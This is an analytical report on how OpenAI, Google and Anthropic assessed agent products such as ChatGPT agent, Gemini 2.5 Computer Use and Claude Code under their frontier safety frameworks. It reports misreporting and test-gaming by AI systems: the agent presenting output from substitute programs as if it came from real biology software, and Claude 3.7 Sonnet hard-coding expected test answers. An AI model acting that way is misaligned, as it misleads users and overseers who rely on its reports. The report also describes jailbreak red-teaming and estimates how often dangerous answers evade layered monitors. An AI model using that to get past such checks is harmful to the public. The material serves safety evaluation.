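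To check this, SecureBio picked ten questions from World-Class Biology, its own very hard benchmark. The answers required a comprehensive literature search, sometimes for one particular publication. o3 usually got them wrong, averaging 1.5 correct out of ten over ten runs. The agent answered four correctly. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the gap. If SecureBio selected them using the same ten o3 runs, a fresh run of o3 would probably have scored somewhat higher.

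Results outside biology make the finding more credible. According to launch figures that Mowshowitz collected in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, the agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, against 50% for o3 and 51.5% for Deep Research. Deep Research could already browse, so a browser alone cannot explain the agent's gain over it. OpenAI had changed both the model's training and its tools, and the published results do not separate the effects of the two.

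Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, spent about ten hours questioning ChatGPT agent. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also handle several related requests in one interaction, which earlier models had to be given separately.

SecureBio's other question sets showed no gain over o3. On its virology test, the agent answered ten questions that o3 could answer and failed fifteen that o3 usually failed. It did worse than o3 on two unpublished sets, covering human pathogens and molecular biology, but each sample had only ten questions and the product had apparently changed during the testing. The agent had begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching and running code, so its scores on those two sets are little evidence of how it performs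 with its tools working.

The agent had mixed results on tasks that required it to act. It scored perfectly in nearly every run of a DNA design exercise and partly succeeded on a task about acquiring pathogens, where it got past an error that had stopped earlier models. When it could not install a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it came from the original software. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

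OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. On knowledge tasks it performed, on average, like a subject matter expert. It did worse on tasks that involved operating tools, and OpenAI thought incomplete responses and technical glitches might be the cause. Those faults made the agent less useful in July, but they are a poor reason to keep a rating low, because better engineering could remove them without any gain in the agent's scientific knowledge.

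The experts thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most. An undergraduate with some biology would still lack laboratory skill and judgment, and the agent made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. They thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. These views don't settle whether the agent meets the High threshold, because an agent that is sometimes wrong can still give meaningful help.

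Experts from Signature Science, the company that had tested Deep Research, tested whether the agent could help design new threats. They found it good at summarising published work but saw no significant advantage over existing resources in designing something new, feasible and dangerous. None of their sessions reached Critical. OpenAI did not report rerunning the automated biology test on which Operator had scored 1%.

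OpenAI compared the hacking ability of ChatGPT agent's model and o3 with browsing off, to avoid contamination. The two performed similarly, but the comparison didn't measure whether a browser would help the agent against a real target. When OpenAI tested the agent on reproducing AI papers, it left browsing on and found no benefit, even though some of the papers' code was online.

The definition of High in biology also limits how much tools can matter. High concerns help for a person, so the agent could approach it by giving better advice, without operating any equipment. Browsing and reading are directly relevant to that kind of help. An agent's ability to act on its own would matter more at the Critical threshold, which includes a model connected to tools that completes the whole production of a threat without human intervention.

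### What the label required

OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards against misuse before a system treated as High in biology is released, as well as security controls that protect the model from theft. In a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces, Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that these safeguards had become "an operational requirement". Until then, OpenAI had justified releasing its models on the ground that they were not capable enough to need such safeguards.

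OpenAI designed the safeguards around two kinds of misuse. A novice might use the agent to obtain or make a known biological threat, or an expert might use it to make or modify one. The company concluded that either person would have to keep consulting the agent for weeks or months. This gives OpenAI more than one opportunity to stop them, so it relied on bans as well as refusals.

OpenAI sorted biological content into three groups. The first is help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use. The second is high-risk dual-use biology, meaning detailed help that could serve a vaccine developer or an attacker. The third is general explanations that would not by themselves let anyone carry out an experiment. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable answers on dual-use topics.

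A two-stage monitor then checks all the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier detects whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model places it in one of the groups and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI measured each stage's recall (the share of relevant content it catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

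| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, in a sample resembling ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology, in a set of hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

A month before the launch, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that such systems need "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The monitor fell well short of that, missing 16% of dangerous content, but OpenAI had made the test unusually hard by including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. As a further safeguard, the agent itself is trained to respond safely. It did so on 87.9% of difficult prompts written by specialists with relevant PhDs, compared with 77.9% for the smaller model o4-mini. On a filtered sample resembling real traffic,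 the agent's figure was 96.9%.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the combined protection. The agent's training fails on 12.1% of the specialists' prompts, and the monitor's two stages together catch about 80% of dangerous answers (0.960 times 0.838). If the training and the monitor fail independently, about 2.4% of such prompts get past both, and someone who tries 50 of them has about a 70% chance of at least one success. The monitor would also have blocked about five answers to that person, which could bring the account to OpenAI's attention. The estimate is only an illustration, because it mixes results from different tests and a trick that fools the model may also fool the monitor. Still, it explains why OpenAI could not rely on blocking alone.

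Automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats look for accounts to ban, including new accounts opened by banned users. In extreme cases, OpenAI may notify the police. It also set up a team to fix newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and began building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the agent to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions. The bounty covered only ChatGPT agent and was open only to approved applicants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Testing began on 29 July, twelve days after the launch, which was too late to inform the decision to release the agent. OpenAI (2026) later made a successor to this scheme a permanent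 private programme and doubled the top reward.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before launch, OpenAI asked 16 testers, all with relevant PhDs and experience of attacking its models, to try to get dangerous information out of the agent. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind some of these and decided on review that its policy allowed the rest, but did not publish how many fell into each group. In 25 other submissions, the testers reported that the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology.

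AISI had more success attacking the safeguards. OpenAI gave it information that an ordinary attacker would not have, including the monitor's reasoning and the text of the content policy. Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for more testing. Outside testing improved the safeguards, but the results don't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find another universal attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards.

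FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent over two weeks and found three weaknesses that let testers get past some of the layers of safeguards but not all. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. This dependence is serious for an agent that may work through many pages and programs before it answers, although monitoring the reasoning can also reveal an intention that the final answer hides.

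OpenAI tested its enforcement process by sending two days of this attack traffic through it. Every active tester ended up in the high-risk queue, and reviewers banned their accounts. The test shows that the process can work from detection to ban, but people hired to attack a system for two days are easier to notice than someone who spreads questions across several accounts over several months.

Another study tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, would help novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes about dangerous biological agents. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both, and ChatGPT agent for one.

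| Quiz topic | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| A bacterium | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

OpenAI found no large effect and took this as some reassurance. But the study had only enough participants to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The 5.8-point gain on the toxin quiz was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The study also lasted an hour, while OpenAI assumes in its analysis that an attacker would use the agent for weeks or months. Because the participants used the version with safeguards, their scores cannot show whether the underlying model had crossed the High threshold.

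OpenAI accepted that some risk remained. Someone might discover a new universal jailbreak, or collect pieces of information that seem harmless separately but are dangerous together. Agent products also carry a risk of their own, because users can follow the agent's progress on screen and might briefly see forbidden information before the monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought this information would rarely be detailed enough to be useful.

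OpenAI published much less about security. Its framework lists practices for protecting a High model, including strict limits on staff access, continuous monitoring and independent audits. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described its access limits, controls on data leaving its systems, monitoring and security teams, but it did not state whether these met the framework's standard for High models or publish any test results. Outsiders therefore could not verify an important part of the protection, since a stolen helpful-only version would have no refusals, monitor or bans.

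When a model is classified as High in any category, OpenAI's framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model causing harm on its own initiative. OpenAI's public account of the agent's biological safeguards covers only malicious users. The company may have prepared a misalignment report internally, but the omission is odd for a product sold mainly on its ability to act by itself.

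### Precaution or timing

Reactions to the label were mostly favourable. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting without definitive evidence and for describing its safeguards in detail. She also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access and how quickly it would detect a real attacker. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, writing that "the time to use such safeguards is when you might need them". A commenter on his article wondered whether the safeguards would stop anyone moderately determined.

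*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that releasing the agent without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He argued that obtaining materials is less of a barrier for biological threats than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought an agent without safeguards could reduce that scarcity by giving advice close to an expert's. His argument does not depend on the agent's ability to use a browser or run programs in a terminal. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) similarly described the agent as "more scientifically knowledgeable", although most of the tests had found no such gain over o3.

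The decision may therefore have been about OpenAI's models in general, and applied to an agent because an agent was the next major release. OpenAI's statements before the launch support this reading. On 18 June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, without singling out agents. Heidecke expected some successors of o3 to reach High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025).

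The safeguards also predated ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had already put early versions on o3, which it still considered below High, and used them to improve its monitors and human review process. AISI began attacking the biological safeguards in May, in what OpenAI described as an ongoing collaboration covering both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. By July, OpenAI had forecast that it would soon need the High label, and the accompanying safeguards were nearly ready.

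The decision was still cautious. Preparing safeguards for a whole generation of models and applying them at the first plausible moment is consistent with OpenAI's framework. But the reason for the High rating affects what it implies for other agent products. If the tools had pushed the agent over the High threshold, developers should expect a browser and a terminal to raise the ratings of other agents too. If the model was already near the threshold and OpenAI was ready to act, an agent with the same tools but a weaker model might not need a new rating.

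### GPT-5 and the same label

On 7 August, three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a general system that sends hard questions to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats that model as High in biology and chemistry, again without definitive evidence but for a different stated reason. OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking was still on the cusp of High, and that it applied the label primarily to prepare the organisation for future updates, which might be more capable.

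SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking through OpenAI's API and found it about as capable as o3. The table gives average scores over ten runs. SecureBio gave each human expert questions suited to their field.

| Benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
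| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | – |

OpenAI's own tests had similar results. The new model scored one percentage point higher than o3 at finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, but o3 remained the best model on hard-to-find biology knowledge. ChatGPT agent with browsing, however, scored highest at correcting laboratory protocols.

OpenAI thus rated gpt-5-thinking High, though it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, even though o3 already scored well above human experts in virology. Scores alone cannot explain both ratings. The better explanation is that by August OpenAI had decided to apply the High label to any leading model near the threshold. This supports the view that ChatGPT agent's rating was based largely on the underlying model.

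GPT-5 is an imperfect test of that view because it could also browse the web and use connectors, so it was not simply the agent without tools. OpenAI might also have hesitated longer over GPT-5 if the agent had not come first. The monitors were already running, so applying them to another product took less work than building them, and a new flagship with weaker protections than the agent would have been hard to defend.

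The evidence for rating ChatGPT agent High was somewhat stronger than for GPT-5, because SecureBio had found a real but poorly measured improvement in searching the literature. That improvement was probably not enough by itself, since Operator had a browser and remained Low in biology, and Deep Research could search and remained Medium under the older scale. The main reason for the rating was the model's closeness to the threshold, and better searching gave OpenAI a further reason not to wait.

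A later study suggests that the precaution was reasonable. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and two universities, found that non-experts with AI help beat experts on several biology benchmarks and consistently did better than people with only internet search. Refusals did little to keep the non-experts from most of the relevant information. Participants did the tasks on computers, not in laboratories, so the study does not establish that a novice could make a weapon, or that ChatGPT agent itself had crossed the threshold.

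OpenAI also carried safeguards over from ChatGPT agent to its general model, GPT-5. It used the same two-stage monitor and reprinted the monitor's accuracy figures from ChatGPT agent instead of testing it again. This saved effort, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to respond to dangerous questions with safe general information where older models would refuse. The monitor's recall on those answers could have been different.

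ChatGPT agent had been available only inside ChatGPT, but with GPT-5, outside programmers could also build gpt-5-thinking into their own products. OpenAI might not know who was using those products, so it introduced an identifier that lets programmers distinguish their customers. This allows OpenAI to block one person without cutting off a whole company. OpenAI also tested this form of access with new attacks. In about 380 hours, 19 people with PhDs in biological fields reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three of the jailbreaks gave information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons, though OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked them. AISI found another jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card.

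## How Google placed its browser agent outside its framework

In October 2025, three months after OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for browser agents, without assessing it under its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's reason was that the model could only operate the controls of a browser or a phone. Versions of the model ran Project Mariner, a browser agent that Google first showed in December 2024.

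### Project Mariner

Google announced Mariner in Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* as a research prototype that worked through a Chrome extension. It read the pixels on the screen and the page's text, code and forms, then typed, scrolled and clicked to complete a task. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, but Google called it slow and not always accurate.

The precautions Google described were aimed at everyday mishaps. Mariner could act only in the active tab and asked before buying anything, and Google was working to make the model prioritize the user's instructions over any hidden in a web page. Google did not mention its framework, but wrote in general terms that it was "performing extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations" on Gemini 2.0 Flash and its prototypes. The AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluation of Mariner and no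 outside testing.

Publishing so little became harder to excuse once Google offered Mariner to paying customers, not just a prototype to a few trusted testers. Google DeepMind's web page *Project Mariner* offers it to American subscribers to the AI Ultra plan and describes agents that work on several tasks at once, in browsers running on virtual machines (simulated computers). Limiting an agent to the tab in front of the user does little to restrict it once it has several browsers of its own. In one example, Mariner finds a furniture order in the user's inbox, then looks on TaskRabbit for someone to assemble it. The page's safety section is one sentence about aiming to prioritise safety and security.

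Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026. In the closing notice, quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), Google told users that Mariner's technology had moved to its other products and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reported that Google was adding most of Mariner's features to that agent and to the Gemini API, the interface through which outside programmers use its models. Google seems never to have published a risk determination for Mariner. The closest thing to one is what it wrote about the Computer Use model.

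### The argument from a narrow interface

Google made Gemini 2.5 Computer Use by further training the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to control interfaces, so the product had new weights and was not a wrapper around an existing model. Versions of the model powered a software-testing agent, Mariner and some features of Google Search, according to Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025).

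In the *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind relied on 2.5 Pro's results for general safety, such as the handling of hateful or dangerous requests, and added safeguards for risks specific to agents. It dealt with severe risks in one sentence. Google reasoned that the model was "not in scope for a Frontier Safety Framework assessment" because customers could use it only through the Computer Use tool, which limited its capabilities to browser and mobile controls.

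Under the restriction, the Computer Use model returns a click or a keystroke when asked for a laboratory procedure, whereas 2.5 Pro can write pages of explanation. But the Computer Use model can still produce text by typing. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, a guide for programmers that covers later models, gives examples in which the typing action enters a string of text at a chosen point on the screen. A model that can type a shopping query into a search box can also type a paragraph into an online document. The output format does not prevent it from typing a dangerous one, though its training or Google's filters may.

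A browser also gives an agent access to other people's software. Google advertised that the model could work behind logins, where a user might have a cloud computing account, an account with a laboratory supplier or a programming environment. OpenAI's first Operator had occasionally completed a biology task in such an environment. An agent's capabilities with browser controls therefore depend partly on which websites it can reach, and Google did not consider those websites in its argument.

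Google also did not fully enforce the restriction. In its launch post, Google told programmers that they could add custom functions to the standard list of clicks and keystrokes. Someone could define a function that passes commands to a terminal, which would let the model run programs while still working through the Computer Use tool. The model might have used such a function badly, since Google had trained it mainly for web browsers, but Google published no test that would show how well it could do so.

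### What Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessment could cover

A better defence for Google would have been that 2.5 Pro's assessment already covered the new model. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could get full written answers from 2.5 Pro, and someone who wanted to automate an attack could connect it to a terminal. The Computer Use model was less useful for either purpose. Training a model to use a browser is also unlikely to teach it virology. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about o3 Operator, but had also compared the agent's biology results with o3's.

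This defence would have required Google to argue, under its framework's rule for later versions of a model, that the extra training had added nothing relevant. Google instead called the model out of scope, and so avoided stating how that rule applied.

The base model's results support the defence better in some areas than in others. Google reported in November 2025 that 2.5 Pro was the first of its models to reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but that it did not reach the critical level. Another model was the first to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, so 2.5 Pro presumably stayed below it.

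Cybersecurity is also the area where an agent's tools matter most. After 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, Google tested more often for cyber risk. Exempting a further-trained version from assessment fits poorly with that policy, even if the extra training had nothing to do with hacking.

The browser model by itself was still probably far from the critical level. When Google assessed its models in the summer of 2025, a model reached that level if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Suppose that writing the attack software accounts for 30% of the cost (an invented figure) and that a browser agent can't help with it. Even if the agent made every other step free, the total cost would fall only by a factor of about 3.3. The reduction stays below a factor of ten whenever a step the agent can't help with makes up more than a tenth of the cost.

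But an attacker could write the software with 2.5 Pro and use the browser agent for the remaining steps. Google's method is well suited to assessing this combination. Its staff broke more than ten major attacks into phases such as reconnaissance, delivery and installation, and asked experts what each phase cost and how much of it AI could take over. A browser agent might reduce the cost of finding targets or setting up accounts, and 2.5 Pro the cost of programming. Google's published results do not cover the two working together. In September 2025, the company also replaced the tenfold definition with a broader one based on additional expected harm at a severe scale, so calculating the cost reduction is no longer enough to decide the question.

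OpenAI's tests of Operator, a similar product, produced low ratings, which gives Google's conclusion some support. OpenAI had adapted two of its existing tests to a screen, and Google could have collected the same kind of evidence by adapting its own. Google had 48 cybersecurity challenges covering reconnaissance, making hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. It could have run the reconnaissance and tool-use challenges through a browser.

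Operator's results were also nine months old and came from a weaker agent. On the browsing test Online-Mind2Web, the company Browserbase measured 65.7% for Google's model and 44.3% for OpenAI's. Operator had still usually reached the final payment step when trying to rent a cloud machine. The same result would not have changed a rating under Google's framework, which has no category for replication, but it shows that an agent using a browser can reach resources that matter for severe risks.

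A month later, Google used a lighter check on Gemini 3 Pro. It had run its main CBRN tests on an earlier version of the model, so it did limited extra testing on the final version to look for changes that would call for a full re-evaluation, and found none. A similar check on the Computer Use model would have given outsiders a reason to believe that the extra training had added nothing dangerous.

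### Deep Think and the full assessment

Two months before it exempted the browser model, Google had fully assessed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model in the same family which outputs only text. Deep Think uses extra computing at run time to test several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google had also trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques and given it high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, so the extra computing alone does not explain its gains.

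Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, against 21.6% for 2.5 Pro, and 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, against 31.6%. Google wrote that it ran its full set of evaluations on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the versions of 2.5 Pro it had already tested.

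To assess Deep Think, eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios in which an attacker with few resources tries to carry out a CBRN attack. They estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of the process. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold and could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. As a precaution, it released the model with additional safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and action against abusive accounts. By November, further analysis had shown that the model was below the critical level.

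In cybersecurity, Deep Think improved on 2.5 Pro but solved only 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's skills test. It stayed at the alert threshold that 2.5 Pro had already reached. Its results on AI research tasks were broadly similar to 2.5 Pro's and below the alert threshold.

Google can defend treating the two models differently. Its tests for CBRN threats mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which Deep Think's training and extra computation were meant to improve. Google trained the Computer Use model to operate web pages, a skill that hardly affects scores on those tests. A developer with limited time for testing should start with the model that has become much better at difficult science.

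Google could point to general benchmarks that showed how far Deep Think had moved from 2.5 Pro, but it offered no comparable evidence that the Computer Use model had stayed the same. For that model, it published only scores on web and phone tasks, which would not reveal a change in programming or scientific ability. The original conclusion may well have been correct, but readers had to infer it from the purpose of the training.

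### Computer use in the general models

The October argument no longer applied once Google put computer use into its general models. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced on 24 June that the general model could now operate browsers, phones and desktop computers. Programmers could combine this with web search and their own functions. The 2.5 model had not supported control of a whole desktop. Google could also no longer argue that the model only returned interface actions, since 3.5 Flash also answers in ordinary text. Quiros says computer use was previously available only in the separate 2.5 model, but Google Cloud's guide also lists a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash.

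Google had rated 3.5 Flash a month earlier, before customers could use the tool. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on the company's assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable general model. It says that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but had no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the areas that the framework covers. Google ran additional cybersecurity tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, and 3.5 Flash did not reach the critical level.

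Quiros mentions no further framework assessment for the new tool. He describes training against prompt injection and optional safeguards for business customers, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had published no test results for its claims about that training. If Google did the training after May, its framework called for a check for material changes when the training ended. If the model already had the skill in May, Google only gave customers access to it, and the earlier tests covered the same weights.

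The table shows how Google made its framework decision for each release. "Alert" means a model reached an alert threshold but not necessarily the critical level.

| Date | Release | Basis for the decision | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Full assessment | Alert in CBRN and cyber; CBRN critical level not ruled out |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Declared out of scope | None |
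| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Full assessment | Alert in cyber |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | Results for Gemini 3 Pro | Unlikely to reach a critical level |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | Below the cyber critical level; others unlikely |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | Below the cyber critical level; others unlikely |
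| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Full assessment | Alert in CBRN and cyber |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach a critical level |

Most of the Flash models therefore have inherited ratings, but Google now gives a reason that outsiders can dispute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results because Flash was the less capable model. Google's assessment of 3 Pro had also considered what the model could do for an attacker "if integrated into an AI system", and included a command line and web search in the cybersecurity tests.

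The reasoning was harder to accept for Gemini 3.6 Flash, because it was better than 3.1 Pro at much of the work that agents do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that it scored 83.0% on a test of computer use, against 76.2% for 3.1 Pro. It scored 49% against 12% on long software engineering tasks, and 63.9% against 42.6% on machine learning engineering. Machine learning engineering is relevant to the framework's AI research thresholds, but Google's extra tests covered only cybersecurity. For AI research, Google stated its conclusion without publishing results.

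The next assessment suggests the conclusion was right. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that a stronger successor to 3.6 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a research project without human help. The successor stayed below the alert threshold for AI research, so 3.6 Flash was almost certainly below it too.

The full assessment of 3.7 Flash put the model at the alert threshold for CBRN because some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that threshold in November 2025. 3.7 Flash remained below the critical level because average scores were modest and some details emerged only when an expert steered the conversation. The experts' finding concerned the information the model gave, not its control of a screen, and the summary table of framework results has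 no separate entry for computer use.

Google reused 3.7 Flash's assessment for 3.8 Flash in September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists computer use among the abilities measured, and it lists software engineering and agentic work among the improvements, but Google again found no material gain in the framework's risk areas. This was a sounder basis than the comparison between 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro, because 3.7 Flash was a close predecessor that Google had assessed only a month before.

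## How Anthropic rated computer use and Claude Code

Anthropic has rated its agent products by rating the models they run on. It did not give a separate AI Safety Level (ASL) to Claude Code, its coding agent, or to the browser and desktop products that followed. Computer use came closest to getting its own rating. When Anthropic launched it in October 2024, the company published a short argument that the new skill did not change the model's ASL, covering each risk area in its policy.

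### Computer use under ASL-2

Computer use was part of a general model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every Claude model at the time had to meet ASL-2, the baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). ASL-2 required training models to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security that could stop most opportunistic thieves. Anthropic had to decide whether computer use required ASL-3.

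According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the company considered whether an early form of computer use would change its threat models (its accounts of who might cause a catastrophe and how) or the tests based on them. It was confident that the existing threat models and tests were adequate "at this level of capability", but called its reasoning preliminary.

For CBRN weapons, Anthropic argued that operating a computer adds little extreme risk unless the model also does well on tests of weapons-related knowledge and skills. This is the most convincing part of the case. Being able to use a computer does not teach a model to explain a laboratory procedure, and the existing tests should detect that knowledge if a later model has it.

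In cybersecurity, Anthropic thought that computer use added little to what existing tools could do. It might help novices run attack scripts through graphical menus, but people who needed that much automation would probably lack the knowledge to be an extreme threat. This argument held only while the model was too weak to supply that knowledge itself.

Anthropic's autonomy tests measured software engineering, which the company treated as an early sign of more dangerous abilities. Models write code as text, so Anthropic saw no reason to think that controlling a screen would speed up their progress in software engineering. That is reasonable for AI research but less so for autonomous replication, which the 2024 policy also mentions, because renting a server usually means using a website, as Operator did in OpenAI's tests.

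The model's scores supported the description of computer use as an early skill. On OSWorld, which tests the use of a whole computer, the model completed 14.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 22% with a limit of 50, compared with about 72% for people.

Anthropic also tested the upgraded model in all three risk areas, which its policy did not require because the model had not triggered the full evaluation protocol. METR and the American and British government institutes tested the model too.

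A separate team looked for ordinary abuse and identified bulk account creation, bulk content distribution, evasion of age checks and abusive form-filling. It considered none of them imminent. Most of these harms come from an agent repeating a simple task thousands of times, which no ASL threshold measured.

### The case for an early release

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes computer use as mainly a way for a model to apply skills it already has, so the company worried more about present-day harms than about catastrophes. Anthropic said it released the skill at once because later models might need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and computer use could make their risks worse. It preferred to find the problems while its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, rather than add the skill for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

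Some evidence supports the argument. By February 2025, Anthropic was using real cases of harm, found by monitoring computer use, to build tests for its next model. It could not have collected those cases without releasing the feature. Anthropic also limited the risk of launching two weeks before the American elections by monitoring election-related requests and steering the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

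Customers will still have computer use when models become dangerous, so releasing it early only helps if the developer repeats its analysis at that point. Anthropic had promised to research its threat models further as computer use improved. The obvious time to do so was the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its first model under ASL-3. The Opus 4 system card includes tests of malicious computer use and prompt injection, but its chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy has no section on computer use. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic still relied on its three arguments from October 2024, which it had based on a much weaker model.

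### One product at two safety levels

Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025 together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a commentary on the launch, describes Claude Code as a research preview for use from the command line. Anthropic placed the model under ASL-2 and did not rate Claude Code separately.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives Claude Code as an example of a setting in which the model sometimes cheated by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. User testing missed this because it was rare and mostly happened after several failed attempts to write a program that passed. Anthropic's automated classifiers found it in records of the model's training. The company reduced the behaviour before launch and advised programmers on how to reduce it further. It treated the behaviour as a fault in the model's training that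 had no bearing on the safety level.

Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models places Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Customers could run Claude Code with either model, so the same software, with the same access to a programmer's files and terminal, was subject to stricter safeguards when the customer chose Opus 4.

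Staufer and colleagues were right to credit Claude Code with an agent-specific card, since Anthropic reports how its models respond to malicious coding requests when they have an agent's tools. However, the safety level in the card applies to the model rather than to Claude Code.

### Why the tests leave little for the product to add

Anthropic can defend this arrangement in the same way as OpenAI, by pointing to tests that used strong tools and versions of the model without safety training. For the Claude 4 models, the setup depended on the risk area:

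- In cybersecurity, the models had a code editor, several terminal sessions at once and a machine with standard security-testing tools. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each challenge.
- In biology, they had search and research tools for questions of knowledge, and specialised tools for longer tasks.
- In AI research, they had various tools, and Anthropic revised its prompts after studying failures.

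Claude Code gives a model a terminal, an editor and a loop to work in. It does not come with a prepared set of attack tools, and its models have their safety training, so someone using it to attack a network would start with less than the model had in the tests. If the model stayed below a threshold in those tests, running it in Claude Code should not push it over. METR later found that Claude Code did no better than a plain loop with the same model, which supports this.

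Anthropic also tested several versions of each model during training, some of which did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or AI research. To be cautious, it gave the people deciding the safety level the highest score that any version had achieved on each test, so the scores represented a somewhat stronger model than the one it sold.

### How Opus 4 reached ASL-3

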